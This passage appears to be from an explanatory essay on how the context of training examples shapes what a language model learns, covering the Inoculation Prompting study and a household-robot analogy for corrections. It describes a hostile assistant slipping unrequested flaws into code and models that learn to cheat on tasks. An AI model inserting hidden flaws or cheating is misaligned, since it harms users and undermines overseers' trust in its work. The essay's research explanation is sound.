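One explanation is that training strengthens whatever in the network makes the examples more likely. Suppose a hostile assistant would slip a flaw into half its programs and a helpful one into one in a hundred. The hostile assistant is 50 times as likely to include a flaw nobody requested. If the user has asked for a flaw, both would supply it almost every time, so the flaw doesn't help identify which assistant wrote it. Training doesn't do this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

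*Inoculation Prompting*, by Daniel Tan and colleagues, supports this with a harmless example. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, using a prompt that said the model always spoke Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model still wrote in capitals, but in English. The prompt had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to make it a lasting habit.

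### How far the comparison with "no" goes

These models face a problem like that of a robot that hears "Not there" and has to work out what the objection covers. Both could draw a narrow or a broad lesson from particular acts, and an explanation can determine how broad the lesson is. "That's Casey's" extends a ban from one mug to all of Casey's things, and "It's for a class" keeps a lesson about flawed code from becoming one about harming people.

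The comparison has limits. Someone who says "no" wants the robot to stop, whereas the training in these experiments makes the bad act more likely, and nobody objects to it. The robot also has to find out which objects or places a rule protects, while the language model carries over something closer to a general way of treating people. A child who hears a reason can ask about it, but training changes the model's weights without giving it a chance to ask what the trainer meant. The experiments show that the context of an act affects what a model learns from it, but not that the model understands a correction as a child does.

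Framing an act as permitted also does not remove the behavior. The inoculated model could still cheat, and it might do so again whenever a later prompt seemed to allow it. Similarly, a household could tell its robot that taking mugs is fine during lessons. This might keep the robot from generalizing to taking other things, but the robot would still get a lot of practice at taking mugs. Preventing the cheating is safer where developers can do it, and the Anthropic researchers found that this worked too.

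For teaching norms, it is more useful to know whether good conduct spreads in the same way. The experiment with simulated residents could help test this. When the model reached for a mug, the resident would say only "no" in one version, and in another would add that the mug belonged to somebody. If reasons determine how broadly a model applies a correction, the model given the reason should be more likely to leave somebody's umbrella alone, and also more willing to use the shared cups.
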